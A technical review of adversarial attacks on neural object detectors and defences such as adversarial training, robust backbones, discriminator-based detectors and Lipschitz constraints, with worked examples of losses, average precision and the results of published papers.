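# Defending object detectors against adversarial attacks: the limits of adversarial training, input transformations and attack detection

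## Object detectors, the attacks on them, and how a defence is measured

An object detector is a model, today almost always a neural network, that finds and names the objects in an image. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label ("pedestrian", "stop sign") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and medical imaging systems use object detectors. Like other neural networks, detectors can be fooled by small, carefully computed changes to the pixels, or by a specially designed pattern printed and held up to the camera. Such a manipulation, called an adversarial attack, can make the detector miss an object, report one that does not exist, or label a stop sign as an umbrella.

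Defences fall into three main classes. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the network's training data. Input transformation alters every image before it reaches the detector, for example by compressing, smoothing or regenerating it, to destroy the attacker's pattern. Adversarial detection identifies attacked images, or the attacked parts of an image, so that the system can reject the image or mask the suspect area. Some researchers instead change the detector's architecture, and a few build certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed.

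### From image to boxes

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Object Detectors in the Open Environment*, divide a detector into four parts. The backbone turns the pixels into a grid of features, numbers that describe what the image contains around each position. The neck merges features from several scales, so that one network can find both a distant cyclist and a nearby lorry. A classification head uses the merged features to output class probabilities, and a box head uses them to output coordinates. Because both heads use the same features, a disturbance in the backbone can affect both labels and positions. Many detectors also have the same backbone, so an attacker without access to the target may succeed with a perturbation computed on another detector.

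The output of a detector's heads is easiest to see in YOLOv3, a fast detector on which much of the attack literature relies. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, describe this output as a large set of candidate boxes, several for each cell of a grid over the image. Each candidate has a centre, a width, a height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and one probability per class. Its confidence is the objectness multiplied by the highest class probability. A candidate with objectness 0.9 and a pedestrian probability of 0.8 scores 0.72, so the detector keeps it if the user has set the threshold at 0.5. An attacker can remove it by lowering either factor. If objectness falls to 0.6, the confidence drops to 0.48 and the detector discards the box, even though the pedestrian probability is unchanged. Some detectors have no separate objectness score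 and use the class confidence for both purposes.

Detectors usually produce several candidate boxes for the same object, so most end with non-maximum suppression, a step that removes duplicates. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (Henderson and Ferrari, 2016) describes the procedure, which runs separately for each class. It keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, for instance 30 per cent. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that is still undecided, until none is left. Changing one score can affect boxes with much lower scores, because a box that now survives can delete others.

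Detectors differ in how they arrive at their candidates. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced what became the standard two-stage design. A small network slides over the feature grid and, at each of roughly 2,400 positions, scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes on how likely they are to contain an object. A second stage classifies the best proposals, as few as 300 per image, and corrects their coordinates. A one-stage detector such as YOLOv3 skips the proposals and predicts boxes and labels in a single pass. The transformer detector DETR, presented in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), replaces reference boxes with a fixed number of slots. Each slot yields either one object or the answer "no object", and training matches every true object to exactly one slot. Training therefore penalises duplicates,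 so DETR needs no step to suppress them afterwards. Some one-stage detectors have since dropped that step too, including YOLOv10 and, according to *YOLO26* (2026), the current model of that name.

### An attack as a search for the worst permitted change

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights until a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, becomes small. An attack turns this round: it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Write x for the image, y for the true boxes and labels, θ for the weights, L for the loss and δ for the change to the image. The attacker's problem is then to

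maximise L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ in Δ,

where Δ is the set of permitted changes. For a whole-image perturbation, a small change to every pixel, the usual choice is Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε}, which means that no single pixel value may move by more than the budget ε. A common budget is 8/255. Each colour channel of a pixel has 256 possible levels, and the attacker may shift it by eight of them at most, about 3 per cent of the range.

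*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) splits L into the three terms that developers typically use to train a detector: classification loss for wrong labels, localisation loss for misplaced boxes, and objectness loss for errors about whether a box contains an object. The attacker can maximise the sum or a single term. To get a particular wrong answer y′, the attacker instead minimises L(x + δ, y′; θ).

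In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can solve the problem approximately with the same gradients that training uses. Chow and colleagues start from the clean image, compute how the loss responds to each pixel, move every pixel one small step in the harmful direction, cut the total change back to the budget, and repeat. Ten steps within a budget of 0.031 (8/255 again) reduced YOLOv3's mAP, an accuracy score out of 100 explained in the worked example below, from 83.43 to 0.31. They also computed a single universal perturbation to add to every image. It was weaker, leaving YOLOv3 at 14.16 mAP, but on a lighter version of the model it took only 1.4 milliseconds to apply, after eight hours of preparation.

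Adversarial perturbations do damage because they are optimised, not because of how much they change the image. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared an optimised perturbation with random noise of the same budget. The detector output 7.5 boxes per frame on clean images, 7.3 and 7.7 under two kinds of noise, and 10.5 under the optimised perturbation. The test used only six frames, so the result is only indicative, but it fits the general point that a model can be stable under random changes and still perform very badly in the worst case.

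For an adversarial patch, Δ allows any change to the pixels inside a small area and none outside it. A printed patch must also still work when seen through a camera. To achieve this, attackers usually optimise the average loss over many simulated angles and lighting conditions, and add penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*). An adversarial texture covers most of an object's surface, such as a whole garment, so that it still misleads a person detector when the wearer turns or the cloth folds. A naturalistic patch comes from an image generator and resembles an ordinary picture, so defences that look for strange-looking patches may miss it.

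A pixel budget is a poor guide to what people notice. Winter and colleagues measured several attacks with LPIPS, a distance between images that follows human judgement more closely. An attack whose largest pixel change was 7 levels scored 0.19, nearly twice the 0.11 of an attack with a budget of 10. Researchers still use the budget because it defines the set Δ exactly, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend it on limited grounds in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that robustness within a pixel budget does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a model without even this robustness will almost certainly fail against them.

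### Why a detector has more ways to fail than a classifier

An image classifier gives each image one label, and an attack either changes that label or does not. An image can contain any number of objects, so a detector has to predict whether each possible object is present, where it is and what it is. An attack can target each of these predictions separately.

A vanishing attack tries to make the detector return an empty list, or a list without one particular object. A fabrication attack raises the scores of candidates that contain no object until the image fills with false boxes. A mislabelling attack keeps the boxes but changes their labels. Other attacks change only the boxes' positions. ShiftAttack, one of the attacks that Winter and colleagues review, finds candidates that fit an object poorly and raises their confidence, so that non-maximum suppression keeps the bad box and deletes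 the good one. Having many candidates can also protect an object, because an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian has to suppress every good candidate on that pedestrian, not just the best one.

Some attacks slow the detector down. The time needed for non-maximum suppression grows roughly with the square of the number of candidate boxes, so an attacker can delay the output by adding phantom boxes, sometimes without disturbing the correct ones much. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that raised the number of candidates in a small YOLOv5 model from 101 to about 19,000 and the time per image from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, although at that setting the model also lost most of the real objects. The paper also reports doubts about the practical threat. In an independent evaluation of four such attacks, none transferred to other YOLO versions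 or model sizes, and each of three defences cancelled their effect on the number of final boxes.

Detectors without non-maximum suppression do not have this bottleneck, and *YOLO26* says its model's running time is constant however many objects appear. The rest of the system can still slow down. In the *TrackFlood* experiments of Gu and colleagues, detector time stayed within 1 per cent of normal, but the false boxes slowed the tracker, the program that follows objects from frame to frame. The effect was modest at a budget of 8/255. With one common tracker, total time rose by a factor of at most 1.47 and no frame missed its deadline. At four times that budget, 62 per cent of frames were late with the same tracker.

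### Box overlap and average precision, with numbers

To score a detector, an evaluator must first decide which predicted boxes are correct. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The prediction counts as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5. If the box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 6,000 / 14,000 = 0.43, and the detector has made two errors, a false box and a missed object. For a box of the correct size, the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a sideways shift of one third of the width.

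Average precision then combines two quantities. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector has found. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes, which the evaluator sorts by confidence and adds one at a time:

| Box | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
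| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Henderson and Ferrari describe a method that replaces each precision with the highest value at the same or greater recall, then takes the area under the resulting curve. Here, precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero, because the detector never finds the fourth pedestrian. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69, which is the AP50, or average precision for one class at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The mean over all classes is mAP, and the mAP (or AP50) on unattacked images is the detector's clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues instead use "AP" for the mean over classes and reserve "mAP" for a further average over several overlap thresholds, so figures from different papers may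 not be comparable even when they have the same name.

An attack that removes boxes 2 and 4 from the example lowers AP50 to 0.25. One that instead adds three false boxes with confidence 0.99 lowers it to 0.32, because the false boxes rank first, even though every pedestrian still has the same box as before. Three false boxes with confidence 0.05 would rank last and leave AP50 unchanged. AP50 uses the scores only to rank the boxes, so it can miss a real failure. If an attack multiplied all five confidences by 0.3, the order would stay the same and AP50 would still be 0.69, but a car whose software ignores boxes below 0.5 would receive no pedestrians.

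### Why success rates do not compare

For this reason, and because mAP does not isolate a particular aim such as hiding one person, many papers report an attack success rate instead. However, each defines success to suit its own attack, as examples from Winter and colleagues show. EBAD, a mislabelling attack, succeeds on an image if the chosen object receives the target label in a box with an overlap above 0.3. For ASC, which hides objects, a prediction is correct if its overlap exceeds 0.5 and its confidence exceeds a threshold that depends on the detector. ShiftAttack is scored by object, not by image, and succeeds if the object has no correct box but has a false one of the right class. Nguyen and colleagues add a hiding attack that succeeds only when every box in the image disappears. If an attack hides three of four pedestrians in a photograph, its success rate is 75 per cent when measured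 by object but zero under that last rule.

The attack budgets are not uniform either. In EBAD, ε limits the total change to a pixel, whereas in another attack, CAA, it limits only the change at each step. Winter and colleagues therefore ran the attacks under common conditions and scored position and label separately. They scored position by average precision with all classes merged into one, and labels by the share of true objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. Against YOLOv3, EBAD lowered the position score by 19.5 per cent and the label score by 51.0 per cent, a difference that one would expect of an attack on labels but that a single success rate would not show.

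### Three tests of a defence

Researchers evaluate a defence by measuring the detector's accuracy on clean images with and without the defence, its accuracy on attacked images and, ideally, the running time the defence adds. The accuracy on attacked images means little unless the reader knows how the researchers made those images.

The easiest test is to compute the attack on the undefended model and pass the resulting images to the defended one. A good result is weak evidence, since attacked images often stop working for reasons unrelated to the defence. Winter and colleagues tested images that one of the attacks from *TOG* had produced with the original YOLOv3 code. The images reduced that implementation's mAP from 78.72 to 1.88, but a second implementation of YOLOv3 still scored 59.47 on them, against 75.84 on clean images. Another attack reduced DETR's mAP to 13.23, but resizing the attacked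 images to their original dimensions raised it to 66.56, so resizing alone would have looked like an effective defence in this test.

A test with an unseen attack shows whether a defence depends on the attacks its designers used to build or tune it. For example, a detector trained on whole-image perturbations might be tested with a patch. Carlini and colleagues set a rule of fairness for such tests: if the designers claimed robustness only within a stated set Δ, an attack from outside that set does not refute the claim. It may still show that the claim is of little practical use, since real attackers need not stay within Δ. An unseen attack is also not necessarily a strong one. The evaluator may well have computed it on the undefended model, in which case it was not optimised against the defence.

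An adaptive attack is a white-box attack on the detector and its defence together. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as one that the adversary constructs after the defence is completely specified, using that knowledge fully and restricted only by the stated threat model. If the defence is a transformation T, the attacker maximises the loss on T(x + δ) instead of x + δ, and so looks for changes that survive the transformation. Some defences make the gradients useless without removing the harmful changes, and attackers have developed techniques for such cases.

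Carlini and colleagues regard success against non-adaptive attacks as necessary but far from sufficient, because they adopt the principle from cryptography that a designer must assume the adversary knows the method. A defender may still keep a secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system.

Even a careful evaluator can understate the danger by averaging each attack's results over all images before combining the attacks. Suppose two attacks each defeat the defence on a different half of the test images. Reported separately, each leaves 50 per cent of the images safe, but an attacker who tries both defeats the defence on every image. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends taking the best attack for each image before averaging. Even then, the test gives only an upper bound on robustness,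 because finding the exact maximum over Δ nearly always takes too much computation. A stronger search may lower the figure, and only a proof can establish a lower bound.

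## How adversarial training works for a detector

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current batch of training images before each update of the weights, then trains on the attacked versions with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this procedure for image classifiers into the form that most later work uses. With x, y, θ, L, δ and Δ as before, the developer's problem is to

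minimise over θ the average, over all training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner problem, in brackets, is the attacker's search described earlier. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the worst permitted version of each image instead of the original.

If training brought the bracketed term close to zero for some image, no permitted change could fool the network on that image. Since finding the exact maximum is infeasible, the developer substitutes an attack and hopes that it comes close. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs the least computation. It takes a single step, x + ε · sign(∇L), which moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack in repeated small steps described earlier, is stronger. To solve the outer problem, the developer treats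 the δ that the attack found as fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and takes a normal training step. The next batch needs a fresh attack because the weights have changed.

To see how far the substitute falls short, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five small images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses and no outliers, so the researchers conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find much more damaging perturbations than PGD does. A poorer substitute gives less protection. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that networks trained on single-step attacks resist those attacks but remain vulnerable to PGD.

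To apply the formula to a detector, the developer replaces the classifier's loss with the detector's. The loss that guides the attack can differ from the loss that trains the weights, and Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) write the two separately in *LipSSD*. They describe adversarial training as still the dominant defence for detectors, but one that usually depends on a specific attack objective, budget and detection loss. Much of the research on detectors has been about the attack objective.

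### Two losses that pull in different directions

Most of these experiments use SSD, a one-stage detector whose training loss is the sum of a classification loss and a localisation loss. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) used two observations to argue against training on the obvious attack, one that maximises this sum.

They first ran single-step attacks on an ordinary detector, targeting each loss separately with a budget of 8. They measured the damage on the candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression, keeping only those whose reference box overlapped a true object by more than 0.5. Attacking either loss lowered both the share of correct labels and the average overlap between predicted and true boxes, as the shared backbone would suggest.

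Zhang and Wang then compared the gradients of the two losses pixel by pixel. The gradients differed in size and often disagreed in direction. They also generated many attacks on one photograph from random starting points and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. The attacks on the two losses partly overlapped, but each kind also filled a region of its own. This evidence consists of plots, and the map covers a single image, so it shows that the losses can conflict but not how often or how badly. The conflict explains why adding the losses might be a mistake. Attacks on either loss are useful for training, but a step meant to increase both at once may not increase either much.

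### MTD, worked for one pixel

MTD (for "multi-task domain") attacks the detector's classification and localisation losses separately, then keeps whichever altered image gives the higher total loss. The attack budget limits how far each pixel can change. For example, if a pixel's value in one colour channel is 120, a budget of 8 lets the attack change it to any value from 112 to 128.

1. **Random start.** Add random noise within the budget to every pixel. This one moves to 123.
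2. **Step on the classification loss.** Move every pixel by 8 in the direction that raises this loss. The slope here is +0.05 per level, so the pixel goes up to 131. That is outside the permitted range, and the algorithm cuts it back to 128.
3. **Step on the localisation loss.** Go back to the noisy image and do the same with the other loss. Its slope is −0.06 per level, so the pixel goes down to 115.
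4. **Comparison.** Compute the total loss for both attacked images and keep the image with the higher one.
5. **Weight update.** Train on that image with the usual total loss.

| Image | Classification loss | Localisation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start (123) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After the classification step (128) | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| After the localisation step (115) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

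The classification version has the higher loss, 2.3 against 1.9, so the detector trains on the image in which this pixel is 128. In a real image, all the pixels change at once and the comparison covers the whole image. One batch may therefore contain some images with a classification attack and others with a localisation attack.

If the developer had added the losses first, the combined slope would have been −0.01. The sign step ignores the slope's size, so it would have moved the pixel the full 8 levels down, to 115, which gives the weaker of the two attacks. An exact search could not make this mistake, because the highest total loss anywhere in Δ is at least as high as the total loss of either of MTD's two candidates. So if separating the losses helps, it must be because the attack used in training only roughly approximates an exact search.

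### What MTD achieved

Zhang and Wang tested SSD on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes, using a budget of 8. Besides attacks on each loss, they used two published attacks that had played no part in the training. DAG pushes objects towards wrong labels, and RAP combines a term for labels with one for the shape of the boxes. The figures are mAP under attack:

| Training | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | RAP |
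|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification attacks only | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localisation attacks only | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Attacks on the summed loss | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| MTD | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

MTD beats training on the summed loss in every column, by 2 to 11 points, although clean accuracy falls from 72.1 to 48.0. Oddly, the detector trained only on localisation attacks is the weakest of the four robust ones against localisation attacks. This was hard to predict, which is Zhang and Wang's main reason for letting the algorithm choose the attack for each image. MTD also helped other detector designs. With YOLOv3, it raised mAP from 0.1 to 27.6 under DAG and from 8.1 to 44.3 under RAP.

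Zhang and Wang also attacked their SSD with images computed on five other detectors. It scored between 49.1 and 49.5, slightly higher than on clean images, so the transferred attacks did practically no harm. Withstanding attacks computed on other models is weak evidence of robustness.

On MS-COCO, a larger dataset with 80 classes, MTD raised the mAP of the same SSD under attack from 2.8 to 16.5. With other backbones and detectors, mAP under attack was between 16.4 and 21.6. That test used only RAP, which on PASCAL VOC was the weakest of the four attacks against every detector in the table. Direct attacks on the classification loss would probably have lowered mAP further. Most of the remaining failures involved small objects or classes that look alike, and some boxes were plainly wrong.

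### Crowded images and common classes

An attack that maximises the total loss over all objects may not harm every object. SSD sums the loss over every reference box that matches a true object, then divides by the number of such boxes. One box with a very large loss can dominate the sum, and so can a class that fills most of the image. The attack then concentrates on those boxes and barely affects other objects, so the detector gets little training in detecting those other objects under attack.

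Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, changed the loss that guides the attack in order to prevent this. Their method, class-wise adversarial training (CWAT), maximises

(1/C) Σ over classes c of (1/n_c) Σ over boxes of class c of [ min(classification loss, β) + min(localisation loss, β) ],

where C is the number of classes in the image, n_c is the number of matched boxes of class c, and β is a ceiling, which they set to 6. Suppose that a street scene has nine matched boxes for cars and one for a bicycle. In the original loss the bicycle has a weight of one tenth. In the new one it has a weight of one half, and the cars share the other half. The ceiling works differently. Once the classification loss of a car box has passed 6, raising it further adds nothing to the total, so its gradient is zero and the attack turns to the boxes that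 are still intact. The new loss shapes only the perturbation, and the weight update uses the ordinary one.

Most of the measurable benefit on PASCAL VOC came from the ceiling. Against a ten-step attack on the classification loss, an SSD trained with a ceiling of 6 on the two overall losses scored 21.8 mAP, compared with 17.3 without it. Applying the ceiling to each object raised the score to 22.9, and also balancing the classes gave no further gain, at 22.4. Balancing did help on MS-COCO, where images usually contain more objects and classes, raising the score from 10.0 to 14.2. Chen and colleagues' own versions of MTD scored 11.0 and 13.0 in the same test, which supports the suspicion that the RAP results on MS-COCO were flattering.

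These gains are a few points, and the detectors still lose most objects under attack. Protection also remained uneven across classes after balancing. On PASCAL VOC, under an attack that used the class-balanced loss, the CWAT detector had an average precision of 43.5 for cars and 3.3 for cows. The detector trained with the ceiling on each object but no balancing had 42.5 for cars and 5.8 for cows.

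### The cost in computing time

Adversarial training is slow because it runs an attack inside the training loop. Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as one weight update. Training with a K-step attack therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as long as ordinary training, according to Shafahi and colleagues. For a classifier trained on the small images in the CIFAR-10 dataset, they report training times of 5,418 minutes with a seven-step attack and 780 minutes without an attack.

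Detectors are larger than classifiers, and running two attacks per image doubles the attack computation. Chen and colleagues count 23 backward passes per weight update for their version of MTD, which takes ten steps on each loss: ten for each attack, two to compare the attacks and one to update the weights. Zhang and Wang's published algorithm takes one step on each loss, so it needs five passes by the same count.

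Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training avoids most of this extra computation. A backward pass works from the loss through the layers towards the input, so once it has computed the gradients for the weights, it needs little extra work to compute the gradient for the pixels. The developer can therefore use the same pass to update the weights and move the perturbation one step. Because this gives only one attack step per pass, the developer repeats each batch m times in a row, and the perturbation builds up over the repetitions. The next batch starts with the perturbation from the previous one. To keep the total work constant, the developer divides the number of epochs, or passes through the training set, by m.

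With m = 8, the CIFAR-10 classifier took 785 minutes to train and kept 46.8 per cent accuracy under a 20-step attack, against 45.8 per cent for the seven-step method. Accuracy drops when m is large, because a network that sees the same few images many times in a row learns less from the rest. *Fast is better than free* (2020) adds that the "free" method is still slow. It takes more than ten hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for the much larger ImageNet, while standard training can take minutes for the first and hours for the second. Both accounts can be true, because Shafahi and colleagues' ordinary run took 13 hours, and "free" means only that the method takes no longer than a long ordinary run.

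One version of CWAT reuses gradients in this way, with four repetitions per batch. It needs two backward passes per update instead of 23, and Chen and colleagues found it 3.19 times as fast as their MTD in practice.

### Starting from a robust backbone

By 2021, researchers had developed several special losses for the attack. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) concluded in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that these losses mattered much less than the initial weights used for training.

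Li and colleagues first retested the earlier methods with a stronger attack. Previous tests had used steps as large as the whole budget, so a pixel could mostly just jump between a few values. The new attack took 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. When it targeted the classification loss of SSD on PASCAL VOC, MTD scored 19.6 mAP, CWAT 21.0, and plain adversarial training on the summed loss 20.7. Zhang and Wang had reported 29.1 for MTD, with the summed loss 11 points lower. Li and colleagues retrained the detectors themselves, so the stronger attack may not account for the whole difference, but separating the losses no longer gave an advantage. Another method, AARD, had a reported score of 41.5 but scored 0.7 under the new attack, less than the 1.3 of a detector with no defence.

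All these methods had one thing in common. A developer rarely trains a detector from nothing, and usually takes a backbone that has already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet. The earlier recipes took an ordinary backbone, pre-trained on clean images, and began adversarial training only with the detection data. Li and colleagues saw two faults in this. Such a backbone is itself easy to attack, and robust training needs a great deal of data, whereas detection datasets are small (16,551 training images for PASCAL VOC). Their recipe leaves the detector's structure alone and changes how it learns:

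- It starts from a backbone that has already undergone adversarial training on ImageNet. Several are publicly available.
- It then trains the whole detector adversarially on the detection data, with "free" training and m = 4.
- During this stage it uses the optimiser AdamW and updates the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate, so as not to erase what the backbone has learned.

The results below are mAP scores under the 20-step attack on the classification loss, for detectors trained on the summed loss. FCOS is a one-stage detector without reference boxes, and DN-DETR is derived from DETR.

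| Detector, dataset and budget | No defence | Ordinary backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, PASCAL VOC, 8 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 25.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC, 8 | 0.1 | 19.0 | 32.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, MS-COCO, 4 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| FCOS, MS-COCO, 4 | 1.4 | 17.7 | 25.2 |
| DN-DETR, MS-COCO, 4 | 0.2 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The special losses still made little difference. For Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC with the new recipe, MTD reached 30.8, while CWAT and the plain summed loss both reached 32.2.

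One experiment varied how much the backbone could change during the second stage. Faster R-CNN scored 30.0 on PASCAL VOC with a frozen backbone, even though that backbone had never learned from an attacked detection image. Training at a tenth of the normal learning rate raised the score to 32.2. At the full rate it fell to 21.2, barely better than with an ordinary backbone, presumably because the large updates overwrote the robust features. The low rate is therefore necessary, at least with AdamW. With SGD, an older optimiser, the score at the full rate fell only to 29.0.

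Li and colleagues suggest that small disturbances grow as they pass from layer to layer, and that robust early layers can stop them while they are still small. To test this on a classifier, they split a ResNet-50 network into shallow and deep halves of about equal size and trained one half adversarially while freezing the other. Under attack, the network with the robust shallow half classified 38.6 per cent of images correctly, and the one with the robust deep half 9.9 per cent. The comparison among detectors is consistent with this. Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR have very different heads, yet their scores on MS-COCO lie within 2.5 points of one another. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with a more modern one, ConvNeXt-T, raised their scores by 4 to 7 points, to about 32 each.

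Even the improved detectors miss a large share of the objects under attack, although the attack budget is half that of the PASCAL VOC tests. They do worst on small objects. With ResNet-50, all three detectors scored between 5 and 7 on small objects under a stricter measure that averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The attacks mainly caused missed objects and false boxes on the background.

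The recipe takes little compute for anyone who can download a suitable backbone. Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN for 24 epochs (a "2×" schedule), which took about as long as ordinary training. Full PGD training with ten steps scored 32.4, compared with 32.2 for the recipe, but took the equivalent of a 20× schedule, about ten times as long, much as the K + 1 rule would predict. When they started from an ordinary backbone and extended adversarial training tenfold, robustness levelled off well below that of the recipe. Pre-training the robust backbone takes three or four times as long as it would on clean images, but one backbone can serve many detectors. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have since combined a robust backbone with reused gradients in *PBCAT* to train detectors on patches.

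## What robust training and robust architectures cost on clean images

Adversarial training usually lowers a detector's clean accuracy, and the loss can be large. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) reported that a standard SSD scored 77.5 mAP on clean PASCAL VOC images, while an SSD adversarially trained with MTD scored 48.0. They noted that robust image classifiers usually lose only a little accuracy, and set out to explain why detectors lose much more.

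More recent figures for classifiers make the contrast less sharp. *VanillaBench* (2026) puts robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 an average of 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier, but only 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same architecture. On ImageNet, the gap to the best ordinary model is 17.9 points. The loss depends a lot on which undefended model is the baseline, and this matters for detectors too.

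### Conflicting gradients

Dong and colleagues' explanation is that training on clean images and training on attacked images change the same weights in different directions. In the first of two tests on a detector trained with MTD, they trained it further on one batch of images and measured the change in loss on another. Training on clean images lowered the loss on most other clean images but raised it on most attacked ones. Training on attacked images raised the loss on most clean images, and the increase was larger.

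The second test compared gradients layer by layer. If g_c is the gradient of the loss on clean images and g_a the gradient on attacked images, their measure of entanglement is

R = (g_c · g_a) / |g_a|².

To a first approximation, R is the improvement on attacked images from a training step on clean images, divided by the improvement from a step on the attacked images themselves. A step on clean images helps just as much when R = 1, has no effect on attacked images when R = 0, and makes results on them worse when R is negative. For example, if g_c = (1, 2) and g_a = (2, −2), then R = (2 − 4) / 8 = −0.25, so a step on clean images would undo a quarter of the progress from a step on attacked images.

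Dong and colleagues found high values of R in the MTD detector, and negative values in the first few layers. They count both as interference, because they expect a well-trained robust detector to have learned all the features that clean and adversarial images share, which would leave the two gradients almost at right angles. Counting the positive values is debatable, since a positive R means that one training step helps with both kinds of image. The negative values and the rising losses are more direct evidence of a conflict, but they come from one trained detector and don't show that the conflict caused the whole 29.5-point loss.

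### RobustDet and its discriminator

If shared weights are the problem, one remedy is to use different weights for clean and attacked images. RobustDet, the detector that Dong and colleagues built, stores several sets of weights θ₁, …, θ_M for a convolutional layer. A small network, the discriminator, takes the image as input and outputs proportions π₁, …, π_M that add up to 1. The layer then uses the mixture π₁θ₁ + … + π_Mθ_M. Suppose there are two sets, and a particular weight is 0.4 in the first and −0.2 in the second. A clean image with proportions 0.9 and 0.1 gives a weight of 0.34, and an attacked image with proportions 0.2 and 0.8 gives −0.08.

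An attacker can also target the discriminator. Dong and colleagues therefore trained it to give similar proportions to images of the same kind, and to keep clean and attacked images apart by a fixed margin. A second version of RobustDet must also reconstruct the clean image from its features, whether the input is clean or attacked.

RobustDet's reported results were far better than those of earlier methods. On PASCAL VOC, it scored 75.4 on clean images, 2.1 points below the standard SSD, and 41.5 under a 20-step attack on the classification loss. The version with reconstruction scored 74.8 on clean images and 45.9 under the same attack. On MS-COCO, clean accuracy fell from 42.0 to 36.7 with RobustDet and to 24.2 with MTD.

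RobustDet's released model still scored 75.4 on clean images, but the method failed when Li and colleagues, who call it AARD, retested it with smaller attack steps. They found that its discriminator worked only against large perturbations and that several small updates could easily bypass it. Smaller steps presumably let the attacker find harmful changes while the discriminator still selects the weights meant for clean images. RobustDet therefore does not show that a detector can be both robust and accurate, because it avoids the trade-off only while the discriminator can recognise an attack.

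### Limiting how far the output can move

A Lipschitz-constrained detector has no discriminator to deceive, and its training need not include attacked images. Instead, the design limits how strongly the network can react to any change in the input. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if, for every image x and every change δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L ‖δ‖₂.

The symbol ‖·‖₂ stands for ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget here limits the total change to the image, whereas a budget of 8/255 limits the change to each pixel separately.

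Computing the exact constant of a deep network is infeasible, but the product of its layers' constants is an upper bound. If three layers have constants 2, 1.5 and 3, the product is 9, so a perturbation of length 0.5 can move the output by at most 4.5. If each layer has a constant of 1, the output can move by at most 0.5. Suppose the output consists of class scores, with "car" at 2.0 and "van" at 1.2. A movement of length 0.5 can narrow the gap between two scores by at most √2 × 0.5 = 0.71. The gap is 0.8, so "car" stays ahead under any perturbation of length 0.5 or less. With the first network, the bound allows the gap to change by up to 6.4, so it can't guarantee that "car" stays ahead.

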